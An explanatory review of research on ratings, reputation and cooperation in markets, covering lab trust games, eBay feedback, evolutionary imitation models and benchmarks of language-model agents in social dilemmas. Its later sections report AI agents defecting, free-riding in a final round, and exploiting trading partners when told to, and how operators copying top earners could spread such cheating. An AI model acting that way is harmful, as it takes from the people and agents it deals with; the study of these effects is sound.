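Camera and Casari ran their groups of four with three other sets of rules. In one, players saw every action in the group but not who had taken it, and cooperation was 59%, no better than without the information. In another, they saw each person's full history under an identification number, and cooperation rose to 82%, which suggests that reports of cheating in a market are of little use unless they identify the cheater.

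Most players tended to use the named records to defect against people who had cheated them personally, and disregarded how a partner had treated others. Once anyone in the group had defected, players became about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate with everyone. A player who had been cheated became about a further 36 points less likely to cooperate with the person responsible. This is mainly direct reciprocity. It works in a group of four, where the same two people meet in one round out of three, but in a market of a hundred they would meet in one round out of 99. The 82% is therefore a poor guide to what names would achieve in a large market.

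Duffy and Ochs tested much more limited records among 14 people paired at random. Cooperation was 17% when players saw their partner's last action, 18% when they saw the average payoff in their partner's last round, 8% when they saw no information, and 55% in fixed pairs. Either record closed about a fifth of the gap between strangers and partners, but only the increase with the payoff record was statistically significant. The payoff record is more ambiguous, because an average of 15 means that one of the two players defected but doesn't show which, but it reveals more about whether defection has begun to spread.

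An earlier experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis also revealed parts of a partner's history to strangers in groups of 10 to 14. As Duffy and Ochs describe it, the disclosures raised cooperation at the start but did not prevent its decline. Camera and Casari report that cooperation averaged 19%, falling from 25% in the first two games to 11% in the last three.

Records help trade more when one side moves first. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, studied a trust game in which three investors and three trustees were paired at random and each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. The investor, like a buyer, could keep 35 points or hand them over. A trustee who received them controlled 100 points and could return 45 and keep 55, or keep all 100.

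Without any record, investors trusted and trustees returned about a third of the time. Duffy and colleagues chose the payoffs so that contagious punishment could work in a small market. A cheated investor who believes that one of three trustees is bad expects 30 points from investing again, less than the 35 from refusing. With one bad trustee among five, the investor would expect 36 points and keep investing, so the threat would no longer be credible. Even with three trustees, the threat of contagion produced little honest dealing.

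Duffy and colleagues then showed investors what their trustee had done in the previous round. Trust and honesty rose sharply when this record was introduced after a period without one. But when a group started with the record and then lost it, trust and honesty did not differ significantly between the two parts. A longer record, which showed the trustee's rate of returning over the whole game and up to ten past actions, raised trust and honesty whether groups started with it or received it later. Keser (2003), whose work Duffy and colleagues review, had also found that longer rating histories work better than a single recent rating.

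There is a good theoretical reason for this. If investors see only the last action, a trustee that has cheated can restore its record with one honest return, and at a δ of 0.8 this is worth doing. Investors then have reason to forgive the trustee, so it loses little by cheating. If investors see the full record, one cheat remains visible until the game ends. Honesty is then profitable when δ is at least 0.45, provided that investors check the record and refuse anyone who has cheated.

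### How much of the gap does a rating close?

*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) is the laboratory comparison closest to an online market. A buyer and a seller each started with 35. The buyer could pay 35 for a good worth 50 to the buyer, which cost the seller 20 to ship. Both ended with 50 if the seller shipped, but a seller who kept the money without shipping ended with 70 and left the buyer with nothing.

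Each market had 16 people, who all knew it would last 30 rounds. In the first version, people traded with changing partners and saw no history. In the second, partners still changed, but buyers saw a record of whether the seller had shipped in the past. In the third, each person kept the same partner throughout.

| Market | Buyers who paid | Paid sellers who shipped | Possible sales completed |
|---|---|---|---|
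| Strangers | 37% | 39% | 14% |
| Strangers with ratings | 56% | 73% | 41% |
| Fixed partners | 83% | 87% | 74% |

Ratings closed about 70% of the gap in sellers' honesty but only about 40% of the gap in buyers' willingness to pay. As a result, they closed a little under half of the gap in completed sales. Bolton and colleagues explain the rest as a public goods problem. A buyer who takes a chance on a seller learns whether that seller is honest, but when partners change, this information mostly benefits other buyers. In a fixed pair, the same buyer can use it in the next round.

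The ratings in this market were also better than most real ones. The computer recorded every shipment automatically and correctly, whereas users of a trading site have to make the effort to leave ratings and may have reasons to distort them. Sellers also could not return under new names. For a market with voluntary ratings, "a little under half" is more likely an upper estimate than a typical result.

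Two differences might help explain why a record helped so much more here than in Duffy and Ochs's sessions, where it closed about a fifth of the gap. Duffy and Ochs showed only the last round. The games also differed. In Clark and colleagues' theory, first-order records can be enough where buyers punish simply by refusing to pay, but they may fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Choosing the seller

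In all these experiments, the computer assigned partners. Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012), in *Competition fosters trust*, compared assigned partners with a market in which buyers chose their seller. Trade went badly when sellers were anonymous. When buyers could recognise sellers and remember their own dealings with them, efficiency (the share of the possible gains from trade that traders realised) quadrupled, but only to about a third. Giving every buyer the complete history of every seller made no further difference.

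When buyers could choose their seller, even minimal information almost eliminated the trust problem. A cheated buyer can switch to a rival at once instead of waiting for the computer to assign the same seller again. The cheat loses every later sale to that buyer, and an honest seller can gain customers instead of only keeping the ones it was assigned.

Differences between the markets can explain why full histories added nothing to personal experience in Huck and colleagues' study but helped in Bolton and colleagues'. Huck and colleagues' traders met often enough to learn about each other directly. Bolton and colleagues' buyers changed partners and had little personal experience to go on, so the record gave them information they otherwise lacked. Huck and colleagues' finding also fits Camera and Casari's observation that people with access to full histories still reacted mainly to how a partner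 had treated them.

Choice of partner can reward honest sellers only if buyers can tell afterwards whether they were cheated. In Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's experiment on expert services, buyers often could not tell, and reputation had little influence. The evidence also comes from small markets, and Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) note in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* that research on reputation and punishment has mostly been limited to relatively small groups. In a market with thousands of sellers, a buyer cannot learn about all of them from experience, so full histories would probably matter more than they did in Huck and colleagues' study.

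### Ratings on eBay

eBay, the online auction site, has provided much of the evidence from outside the laboratory. Buyers there pay before they receive the goods, and both sides of a sale have been able to leave feedback. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards who sold matched lots under two kinds of name. Some went on sale under the dealer's usual name, which had a long and favourable record, and the rest under new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more to the established seller. Since the same person sold similar cards in both cases, the difference measures the value of the record much better than a simple comparison between different sellers would.

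An 8% premium is not a strong deterrent by itself. Suppose a new seller of company figures gets 10 cents a sale and an established one gets 10.8. If cheating earns an extra 6 cents today and loses the seller only the 0.8-cent premium on each later sale, honesty pays only if the seller expects at least 7.5 more sales, which requires a δ of at least 0.88. The threshold was 0.6 when a cheat lost all later sales. But a seller with a poor record can also lose customers, so the premium may understate the loss from cheating.

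Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time. Weekly sales grew by about 5% before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by about 8% afterwards. Further negative ratings arrived about 25% faster than the first had. Buyers responded to the ratings, but sellers seem to have taken less care of their reputations once they had lost a clean record.

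Sellers with worse records were also more likely to leave the site, and shortly before they left they received more negative ratings than their career average. The increase could mean that sellers who planned to leave stopped caring about future sales and exploited their remaining customers, or that sellers whose businesses were failing shipped late or sent poor goods without meaning to cheat. Ratings alone cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, a good past record is least reliable just before a seller leaves.

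More recent work confirms that ratings have value beyond eBay. In *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets*, a meta-analysis of 107 studies, Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens (2021) found that sellers with better reputations did better on several measures of prices and sales, although the size of the advantage varied widely. Most of these studies observe sellers instead of assigning reputations to them, so part of the advantage may reflect real differences in quality that buyers would have noticed even without ratings.

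### Do people use higher-order records?

Most experiments on this question use a helping game, in which one person can give something up so that another gains more. As in the data swap, a first-order record does not distinguish people who refuse to help a selfish partner from people who are selfish themselves.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, compared first-order and higher-order information about a partner. When helping was expensive, people helped more if they could see their partner's last action. They helped still more, whether the cost was high or low, if they could also see what that partner's own partner had done before. People can therefore make some use of higher-order information when the record is short and easy to read.

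An experiment in Marietta Leina's *Three essays on indirect reciprocity* (2024) compared image scoring, which records only whether a person has helped in the past, with good standing, which also considers whom they helped. Image scoring led to more help overall, especially when everyone faced the same cost of helping. Good standing directed help more towards people who helped others, and people with low costs formed something like cooperative clubs.

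More help overall is not necessarily better for a market, because a record that leads people to help almost everyone also rewards those who never help in return and gives them little reason to change. In a second experiment, Marietta Leina reduced image scoring to a single good or bad mark, which good standing already used. She also tested a stricter version of good standing, which sustained reciprocal help best. Participants' beliefs about what others would do also strongly influenced how well each record worked, much as in the experiments without records.

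### Where people depart from the thresholds

The theory's thresholds assume that people care only about their own earnings. If so, trust should disappear when everyone knows which round is the last. Duffy and colleagues ran their trust game without records for exactly five rounds, the average length of the open-ended version, and found about the same rate of trust and honesty in both, roughly a third. The threat of future punishment can hardly explain this rate, since it was no higher in the open-ended version, where such a threat was possible.

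Investors who trusted gave up a certain 35 points for a chance of 45, which is profitable only if trustees return at least 78% of the time. When trustees return one third of the time, investing yields 15 points on average, 20 fewer than not investing. Some people trust even when it loses them money, which helps honest newcomers make a first sale but also makes those people easy to cheat.

An open-ended future seems to matter more when partners can respond to each other. Duffy and Ochs cite an experiment by Dal Bó (2005) in which people cooperated less in fixed-length prisoner's dilemmas than in open-ended ones with the same expected length. Even so, people do not switch abruptly from cooperating to defecting at a threshold. In two of Duffy and Xie's versions with eleven robots, people cooperated 36% and 44% of the time even though defecting was more profitable.

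People also punish cheating when it does not pay. In another version of Camera and Casari's anonymous groups of four, players could spend 5 points after a round to take 10 from their partner. Players who had cooperated and been cheated did this 58% of the time, although a selfish player never would, because it loses points and the two may not recognise each other again. Cooperation rose from 60% to 74%. Efficiency rose less, from 60% to 65% of the maximum, because punishment destroyed earnings.

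The main benefit may have been that victims did not turn against others. After paying to punish a cheat, 76% of players cooperated in the next round, compared with 47% of those who had been cheated and did not pay. The two groups may have differed in temperament, so punishment may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that victims who can punish the cheat specifically are less likely to take revenge on the next stranger, and contagious punishment depends on that revenge.

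A record can encourage honesty even if most people ignore it. In the last version of their trust game, Duffy and colleagues charged investors 2 points to see a trustee's full history, and trustees did not know who had looked. Only about a quarter of investors paid. At a δ of 0.8, if the other investors always trusted without checking, at least 56% would have to check for honesty to be more profitable for a selfish trustee. Trust and honesty were still significantly higher than without a record. Trustees may have overestimated how many investors were checking, or a small chance of being seen may have been enough for some to behave as they already preferred to.

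## Imitation and selection in small populations

The thresholds for δ apply to traders that work out which conduct earns the most. An agent's conduct can also change without that calculation. Suppose an operator runs several agents, compares their earnings over a month, and gives the worst earner the instructions or underlying model of a better one. Conduct that earns more then spreads, even if nobody knows why it earned more. Evolutionary game theory studies this process. An agent's earnings determine its fitness, which is how likely others are to copy it.

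With random matching, a larger market made honesty harder because a cheat rarely met its victim again. Imitation creates a different problem in small markets, where an agent can get ahead by making others poorer. In the data swap, a trader that withholds from an honest partner gains 6, and the partner loses 15. In a market of four, that loss lowers the other three traders' average by 5, so the cheat moves 11 ahead of their average. In a market of a hundred, the same loss lowers the others' average by only 0.15, so the cheat moves about 6 ahead.

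### How one trader's strategy takes over

The standard model of copying is the Moran process, which *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) applied to games. The number of traders, N, stays fixed. At each step, the process picks one trader to copy, with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a trader drawn at random. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) describes the same step as learning, in which a random trader decides to change and imitates a "teacher", who is more likely to be a fitter trader.

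In an example market of four traders, each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, both traders earn 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Three of the traders always defect. The fourth plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. When it plays a defector, it earns 9 and the defector earns 14. Two defectors earn 10 each when they play each other, and two tit-for-tat players would earn 30 each.

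If a trader's fitness is 0.9 plus a tenth of its average payoff, the one tit-for-tat player has a fitness of 1.8 and each of the three defectors has about 2.03. The process copies the tit-for-tat player with probability 1.8/7.9, or 23%, and the copy replaces a defector three times in four. The number of tit-for-tat players rises to two with probability 17%, falls to zero with probability 19%, and otherwise stays at one. If it reaches two, tit-for-tat has the higher fitness, 2.5 against 2.17, because each tit-for-tat player now earns 30 from the other.

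If no new strategies appear, copying continues until all four traders behave alike. The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy ends up as everyone's. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the defectors' fitness divided by the tit-for-tat players' fitness when there are one, two and three tit-for-tat players. Then

ρ = 1/(1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + q₁q₂q₃) = 1/(1 + 1.13 + 0.98 + 0.70) = 0.262.

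If both strategies had the same fitness, each trader would be equally likely to take over and ρ would be 1/N, here 0.25. Selection favours a newcomer if its ρ is above 1/N. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of traders.

| Traders | Chance that one tit-for-tat player takes over | Chance by luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 32.2% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 26.2% | 25% |
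| 100 | 4.0% | 1% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.01% |

Tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size. With two or three traders, the first-round loss to a defector puts it too far behind. With ten thousand, it needs hundreds of copies before tit-for-tat players meet each other often enough to catch up, and selection removes it long before then. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues found this pattern for a wide range of payoffs in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004).

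### How many rounds honesty needs

Nowak and colleagues also derived a simple condition for weak selection, where payoffs have only a small influence on who gets copied. Suppose two A players earn a each and two B players earn d each, and that when A meets B, A earns b and B earns c. Selection favours A replacing B if

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

For tit-for-tat (A) against constant defection (B) over an average of n rounds, a is 3n, b is n − 1, c is n + 4 and d is n. The condition then reduces to

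n(2N − 4) > 6N + 3.

With three traders, n must exceed 10.5, which means at least 11 rounds. With four, it must exceed 6.75, which means at least 7. In a very large population, n only has to exceed 3. With two traders, the left side is zero and no number of rounds is enough, because a tit-for-tat player never catches up with the defector that beat it in the first round. The limits for the data swap are nearly the same, at 10 rounds for three traders, 6.5 for four and 3 for a large market.

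Honest dealing takes more repetition to start than to maintain. If everyone already plays tit-for-tat, constant defection loses its advantage at two rounds (δ = 0.5). For tit-for-tat to spread from a single player, δ must exceed 0.67 in a large population and about 0.90 in a population of three.

The large-population limit is an example of the one-third rule. In an infinite population, tit-for-tat grows only if its share already exceeds 1/(2n − 3), where n is the number of rounds, because tit-for-tat players must meet each other often enough to make up for their losses to defectors. With ten rounds, this threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. Nowak and colleagues proved that, in a large finite population under weak selection, a single newcomer's strategy is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone whenever the threshold is below one third. Tit-for-tat meets this condition when the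 game lasts more than three rounds.

The one-third threshold is an average over the newcomer's path to takeover. Under weak selection, a newcomer's prospects depend on its payoff lead or deficit at every possible number of copies. Small numbers count most, because every takeover starts there and most attempts get no further. In a population of size N, the weight for i copies is N − i. The newcomer's average share of the population under these weights is about one third, so its prospects depend on whether it is ahead at that share.

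In a small population, selection can even favour a strategy that earns less against every possible partner. In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, A earns 3.1 against an A player and B earns 3. Against a B player, A earns 1.02 and B earns 1. But when A and B meet, A earns 1.02 and B earns 3. Selection favours B in populations of up to 30 and A in populations of 51 or more. In populations between those sizes, neither replaces the other more often than it would by chance. An operator that tested both strategies on twenty agents trading among themselves would probably keep the wrong strategy, B.

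### Sellers who copy other sellers

In a trust game without records, imitation usually eliminates trust. *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020) simulated the game in well-mixed populations, where anyone can meet anyone, and on several kinds of network. Trust evolved only on a network with a few very well-connected players, and only under a particular rule for counting their payoffs.

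Many of these models let every player act as both buyer and seller. Lim (2020), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, separated the two roles, so that players copy only others in the same role. A seller then cannot raise its rank by making a buyer poorer, because the buyer is not one of its rivals. This removes the small-market advantage of hurting others, and small numbers then matter mainly because they increase the role of chance.

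Lim's fixation formula shows the size of this effect for the company figures. Suppose every buyer pays, and each cent of profit adds 1% to a seller's fitness. An honest seller earns 4 cents and a cheat earns 10. Among five sellers, a lone cheat takes over from honest sellers 22% of the time, and a lone honest seller takes over from cheats 18% of the time. Among a hundred sellers, the chances are 5.5% for the cheat and 0.02% for the honest seller. Cheating has the same fitness advantage in both markets, but with only five sellers, luck makes the two takeovers almost equally likely.

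Buyers in Lim's model also adapt, and they learn to trust when sellers happen to be honest. When both groups had the same size and strength of selection, complete dishonesty was the most common state among sellers. When selection was weak among sellers and stronger among buyers, full trust with nearly full honesty became the most common state, although average trust and honesty were only moderate. Having far fewer sellers than buyers also raised trust and honesty. But nothing in this model rewards an honest seller, so a market that becomes honest this way can lose its honesty just as easily.

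### What buyers know and how often they err

Information gives sellers a reason to be honest. In *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust*, Manapat, Nowak and Rand (2013) gave buyers some chance of knowing what a seller would do before they paid. With the company figures, if uninformed buyers always pay, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when that chance is 0.6 or more. This holds even if no buyer ever returns.

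When buyers were likely enough to be informed, their model settled on trusting buyers and honest sellers. At intermediate probabilities it cycled, as Manapat explains in ProSocial World's *The Evolution of Trust* (2013). In the company example, only honest sellers make sales while uninformed buyers refuse to pay, so honesty spreads. Once two thirds of sellers are honest, uninformed buyers gain by paying. If the chance that a buyer is informed is below 0.6, cheating then becomes more profitable than honesty and spreads until uninformed buyers stop paying. An average over several cycles would look like a stable market with moderate honesty, although individual sellers kept changing their behaviour.

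Cycles also occur without any records. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) reports them in finite populations of constant defectors, constant cooperators and tit-for-tat players. Once tit-for-tat has eliminated the defectors, constant cooperators do as well as tit-for-tat players and can multiply by chance, after which a new defector can exploit them. A market where nobody has cheated for a long time is similarly vulnerable, because buyers that don't check records do as well as those that do until a cheat arrives.

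Real records also contain mistakes. *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2012) models sellers with a good or bad mark that every buyer can see. Some buyers rate sellers by their conduct, and the rest always give a good mark. Both kinds sometimes enter the wrong mark by accident. The market is infinitely large, so chance has no influence on which strategies spread, and the same buyer and seller almost never meet twice.

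The table applies Masuda and Nakamura's formulas to a market where 5% of marks are wrong and buyers act against their intention 10% of the time. The last column gives the minimum profit from an honest sale, as a share of the profit from cheating, for an honest market to be possible.

| Buyers who rate by conduct | Honest sellers | Honest profit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 16% |
| 50% | 91% | 28% |
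| 20% | 82% | 49% |

With the company figures, an honest sale earns 40% as much as cheating, so honesty is possible if half of the buyers rate by conduct but not if only a fifth do. Buyers' mistakes don't affect the share of honest sellers, but they make the honest market harder to sustain. If all buyers rate by conduct but make mistakes 20% of the time, the profit needed from an honest sale rises from 16% to 30% of the profit from cheating.

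When every buyer rates by conduct, the share of cheats equals the share of wrong ratings. If there were fewer cheats, most bad ratings would be mistakes and buyers could profit by ignoring them, which would make cheating worthwhile again. More accurate ratings therefore reduce cheating directly, but some cheats will remain as long as some ratings are wrong.

Even in the honest market, many buyers ignore marks. Without errors, when an honest sale earns 40% as much as cheating, 60% of buyers refuse badly rated sellers, the same share that makes a very patient seller honest. But a market in which nobody buys and every seller would cheat is also stable in this model. A market's starting point determines which outcome it reaches, and more rating or a higher honest profit widens the range of starting points that lead to honesty.

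### One artificial agent among a hundred people

All buyers in Masuda and Nakamura's market see the same marks. Without a shared record, each person has a private opinion of everyone else, so observers can judge the same act differently. If Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat, someone who thinks well of Bob will conclude that Ann is the cheat, a problem known as the punishment dilemma.

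Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied whether a single artificial agent could reduce that dilemma. In their model, a hundred simulated people play a helping game. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those they consider good, and people tend to switch to strategies that earn more. The artificial agent never changes its strategy, and nobody imitates it. With probability τ, a person's next interaction is with this agent instead of another person.

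Pires and Santos compared image scoring with three rules for judging people that also consider the recipient's reputation:

- Simple standing disapproves only of refusing a good person.
- Stern judging approves of helping good people and refusing bad ones, and disapproves of everything else.
- Shunning approves only of helping a good person.

Without the artificial agent, people almost never helped under these three rules, even when the recipient would gain much more than the helper gave up. People helped more under image scoring, because it doesn't require observers to agree about the recipient, but help was still far from universal.

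An artificial agent that helped only those it considered good increased cooperation under all four rules. Under simple standing, help came close to its maximum even when τ, the share of interactions involving the agent, was small. Under stern judging and shunning, help barely changed at low τ, then jumped to almost universal once τ was large enough. A rough calculation from the model's payoff formulas shows how such a jump can arise. If the agent recognises helpers perfectly and nobody else discriminates, helping yields a higher payoff than refusing when τ times the benefit exceeds the cost. If the benefit is three times the cost, the threshold is about a third of all interactions.

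The agent works partly because it judges people from its own dealings with them, which makes it easier to tell helpers from defectors. People also observe how others treat the agent. They judge the agent only by whether it helps, regardless of whom. Pires and Santos take this assumption from research on how humans judge machines. As people's opinions of helpers and defectors grow more distinct, they can better direct their own refusals at defectors.

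People can agree about reputations without cooperating. When the agent was present, people disagreed less about reputations under simple standing and stern judging, but more under shunning. Without the agent, shunning had led to broad agreement that almost everyone was bad.

The agent has to be selective about whom it helps. Under image scoring and simple standing, an agent that helped everybody reduced cooperation because it also helped defectors. An agent that never helped usually reduced cooperation too. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) reports similar results for public reputations, and also finds that a fixed negative opinion of artificial agents weakened their benefit.

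For a market of agents, the closest equivalent would be a large buyer or a platform that deals with everyone except known cheats. But with the artificial agent present, most of the simulated people came to help unconditionally and relied on the agent to discriminate. If the agent then failed or changed its rule, these people would be easy to exploit. The model also assumes that all copies of the agent share one opinion, so they make the same mistakes. It involved no real people or language models.

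### Six language models at one table

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to the behaviour of real language models. Six agents start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every agent contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the total reaches 120, they keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. The game has no ratings and no way to refuse a partner, so it tests selection without reputation.

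Huynh and colleagues ran five models: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of them contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. Gemini almost always contributed the equal share. Qwen usually contributed 2 per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When a mixed group entered the last round needing one equal share from each agent to reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

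Suppose the Qwen agent always skips the last round and the probability of catastrophe, p, is 0.9. The pool ends at 118, 2 units short of the target. Qwen has 22 units left and each Gemini agent has 20, and they all keep their units with probability 0.1, so Qwen's expected earnings are 2.2 units and each Gemini agent's are 2.0. If Qwen had contributed 2 units in the last round, everyone would have kept 20 for certain. Skipping the round therefore makes Qwen worse off, but it still expects to earn more than the other agents at its table. In general, unless catastrophe is certain, an agent that contributes less than the others at its table expects to earn more than they do.

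Huynh and colleagues used average payoffs from groups that mixed two models to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to imitate higher earners. The models did not copy one another in the games themselves. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, selection gave the most weight to Qwen. At p = 0.9, the highest risk used for mixed groups, groups reached the target in 47% of games when selection determined the model, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random.

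In a population of 30 with randomly mixed tables, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. It began to do so at a population of only seven or eight. To see why, suppose again that a single Qwen agent always spoils its table. In a population of six, every Gemini agent shares that table. In a population of seven, a Gemini agent avoids Qwen one time in six and then keeps 20, so Gemini's average is 5 while Qwen's is still 2.2. Qwen still earns more than its tablemates, but less than the average Gemini agent. In a population of 30, Gemini's average is about 17.

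A larger population did not help at low risk, where selection favoured Qwen in both populations. The results also changed under weak selection or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidate models. All the payoffs came from one wording of the instructions, and other wordings changed how often Qwen skipped the last round. The switch at seven or eight agents is therefore specific to this game and these five models. More generally, it matters whether the agents being compared share the damage they cause.

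### Copying in a real market

In a market of agents, copying could happen when users move to the model with the best trading results, when operators share successful instructions, or when a developer trains a model on its profits. The relevant population is the set of agents being compared, which may be much smaller than the market. An operator with six agents that trade mainly with each other is in the one-table case, even if thousands of other agents are active. The operator would be rewarding its agents for taking money from each other. Comparing agents that trade with separate groups of partners, or scoring each group by its total earnings, would remove that reward.

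Imitation in such a market would also be less gradual than in the Moran process. A few models may run most of the agents, and one update could change thousands of them at once. Honest conduct could therefore collapse suddenly, but it would also be easier to introduce. A lone tit-for-tat player has almost no chance of spreading among ten thousand defectors, but in the ten-round example, an operator that switched a tenth of the agents to tit-for-tat in one update would exceed the 6% barrier.

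The period over which an operator compares agents' earnings also matters. In *BazaarBench*, telling agents to exploit others raised their earnings over the simulated week. An operator that copied the best earners every week would have spread the cheating, even if bad ratings would have made it unprofitable within a few months. Reputation can lead an operator to copy honest agents only if a bad record reduces a cheat's earnings before the operator chooses which agents to copy.

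## Repetition and reputation in the CoopEval benchmark

A bad record costs a cheat money only if other agents read it and act on it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They had six models play the same games under different rules. Under some rules, a model kept the same partner. Under others, it got a new partner every round and saw how that partner had behaved before.

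The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. When partners were fixed, every possible pairing of models played each game three times. The models made more than 50,000 decisions across the whole study. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points, and the instructions omitted the games' names so that a model could not recall a textbook answer.

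### The games and the matching

In the trust game, an investor has already given a trustee $1 and decides whether to add $4 more. The trustee's business quadruples the money, and the trustee then either splits the proceeds equally or keeps everything.

| Trust game | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Investor adds $4 | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Investor holds back | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

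The first number in each cell is the investor's payoff. The trustee chooses without seeing the investor's choice, unlike the seller of company figures, which knows that it has been paid. The trustee earns more by keeping everything, whether the investor invests (20 instead of 10) or holds back (4 instead of 2). An investor that works this out holds back, and each player ends with 4 instead of 10.

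The other three games also punish cooperation in a single round:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute one unit. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2 and the other earns that same price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.

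Under the Repetition rule, the same players meet every round and see what happened in the last three. Under Reputation, each player meets a random new partner every round and sees that partner's last three rounds with others. Reputation− shows only those rounds, while Reputation+ also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done before they met, and what their partners had done before that.

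The models were told that another round would follow with probability 0.8. That δ is high enough for honesty to pay. A trustee that would lose all further trust by cheating prefers to share if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 4δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 0.625,

and the same calculation gives 0.5 or less for the other three games. To keep luck out of the results, Tewolde and colleagues ran every repeated game for 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, in line with the chance of reaching them.

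CoopEval also tested two other mechanisms for comparison. A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players can read in advance. A contract specifies payments between the players for each action. The models proposed designs for each mechanism and voted on them. Both mechanisms need a way to bind the players to the result, which agents trading without a court may not have.

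### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues proved one theorem for all these mechanisms. If every player strictly prefers an outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the single game, such as 10 each instead of 4 each, players can reach that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium with a mediator, with a contract, or, if δ is high enough, under Repetition or the richer record. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which, like Ellison's sequential equilibrium, rules out empty threats.

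The proof for Repetition uses a strategy called grim trigger, in which a single defection sends everyone back to the single-game equilibrium permanently. This is the same kind of threat as the buyer's refusal ever to return to a seller that cheated.

When partners change, the proof relies on labels. Everyone starts with a good label and loses it by defecting against a good partner. Two good players cooperate, and any pair that includes a bad player defects. To label a partner who has defected, a player has to know whether the player it defected against was good, which depends on how that player had treated its own partners, and so on back to the first round. The proof therefore needs the richer record with no limit on its length. For the simpler record, and for any record cut off after a few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues proved only a Nash equilibrium, in which players may threaten punishments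 they would have no reason to carry out. The experiments used three-round records, so only this weaker result applies to them.

The simpler record may still have been enough in the prisoner's dilemma. It lists what both players did in each round, which is all the information Wolitzky's rule requires. Under that rule, a trader is in good standing if both sides did the same thing in each of its past deals. With a three-round record, a player who cheated would gain 1 point and then lose 1 point in each of the next three rounds. Discounted to the present, those losses total 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, which is more than the gain.

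Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, so none of this predicts what models will do. Tewolde adds in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a model may fail to recognise the cooperative equilibrium, fail to choose it, or carry it out badly.

### Results by game

In single games, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about one time in five.

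The table converts the average payoffs to a scale on which 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 9% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Same partners | 89% | 77% | 33% | 36% |
| New partners, simpler record | 67% | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| New partners, richer record | 43% | 36% | 10% | 2% |
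| Mediator | 81% | 83% | 47% | 67% |
| Contract | 78% | 84% | 88% | 71% |

In the trust game, the average payoff was 4.56 in single games and 9.31 with a fixed partner. When partners changed, it was 8.00 if models saw the simpler record and 6.55 if they saw the richer one. A fixed partner worked better here than a mediator or a contract, although it requires no outside enforcement.

These averages measure trust more directly than honesty. If the investor adds $4, the two payoffs sum to 20 whether or not the trustee shares. If the investor does not, they sum to 8. The trust column therefore gives the percentage of rounds in which investors trusted, and a market of gullible investors and dishonest trustees would score 100%. This probably did not happen with fixed partners, because all six models earned between 9.06 and 9.57, and a model that often got away with cheating would have earned more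 than the others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the percentages are the share of cooperative choices. The average payoff was 1.77 with a fixed partner, 1.41 with the simpler record and 1.36 with the richer one. Records helped least in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. In the first round of those games, before anyone had a record, most models undercut or free-rode at least half the time, which gave many agents a bad record from the start.

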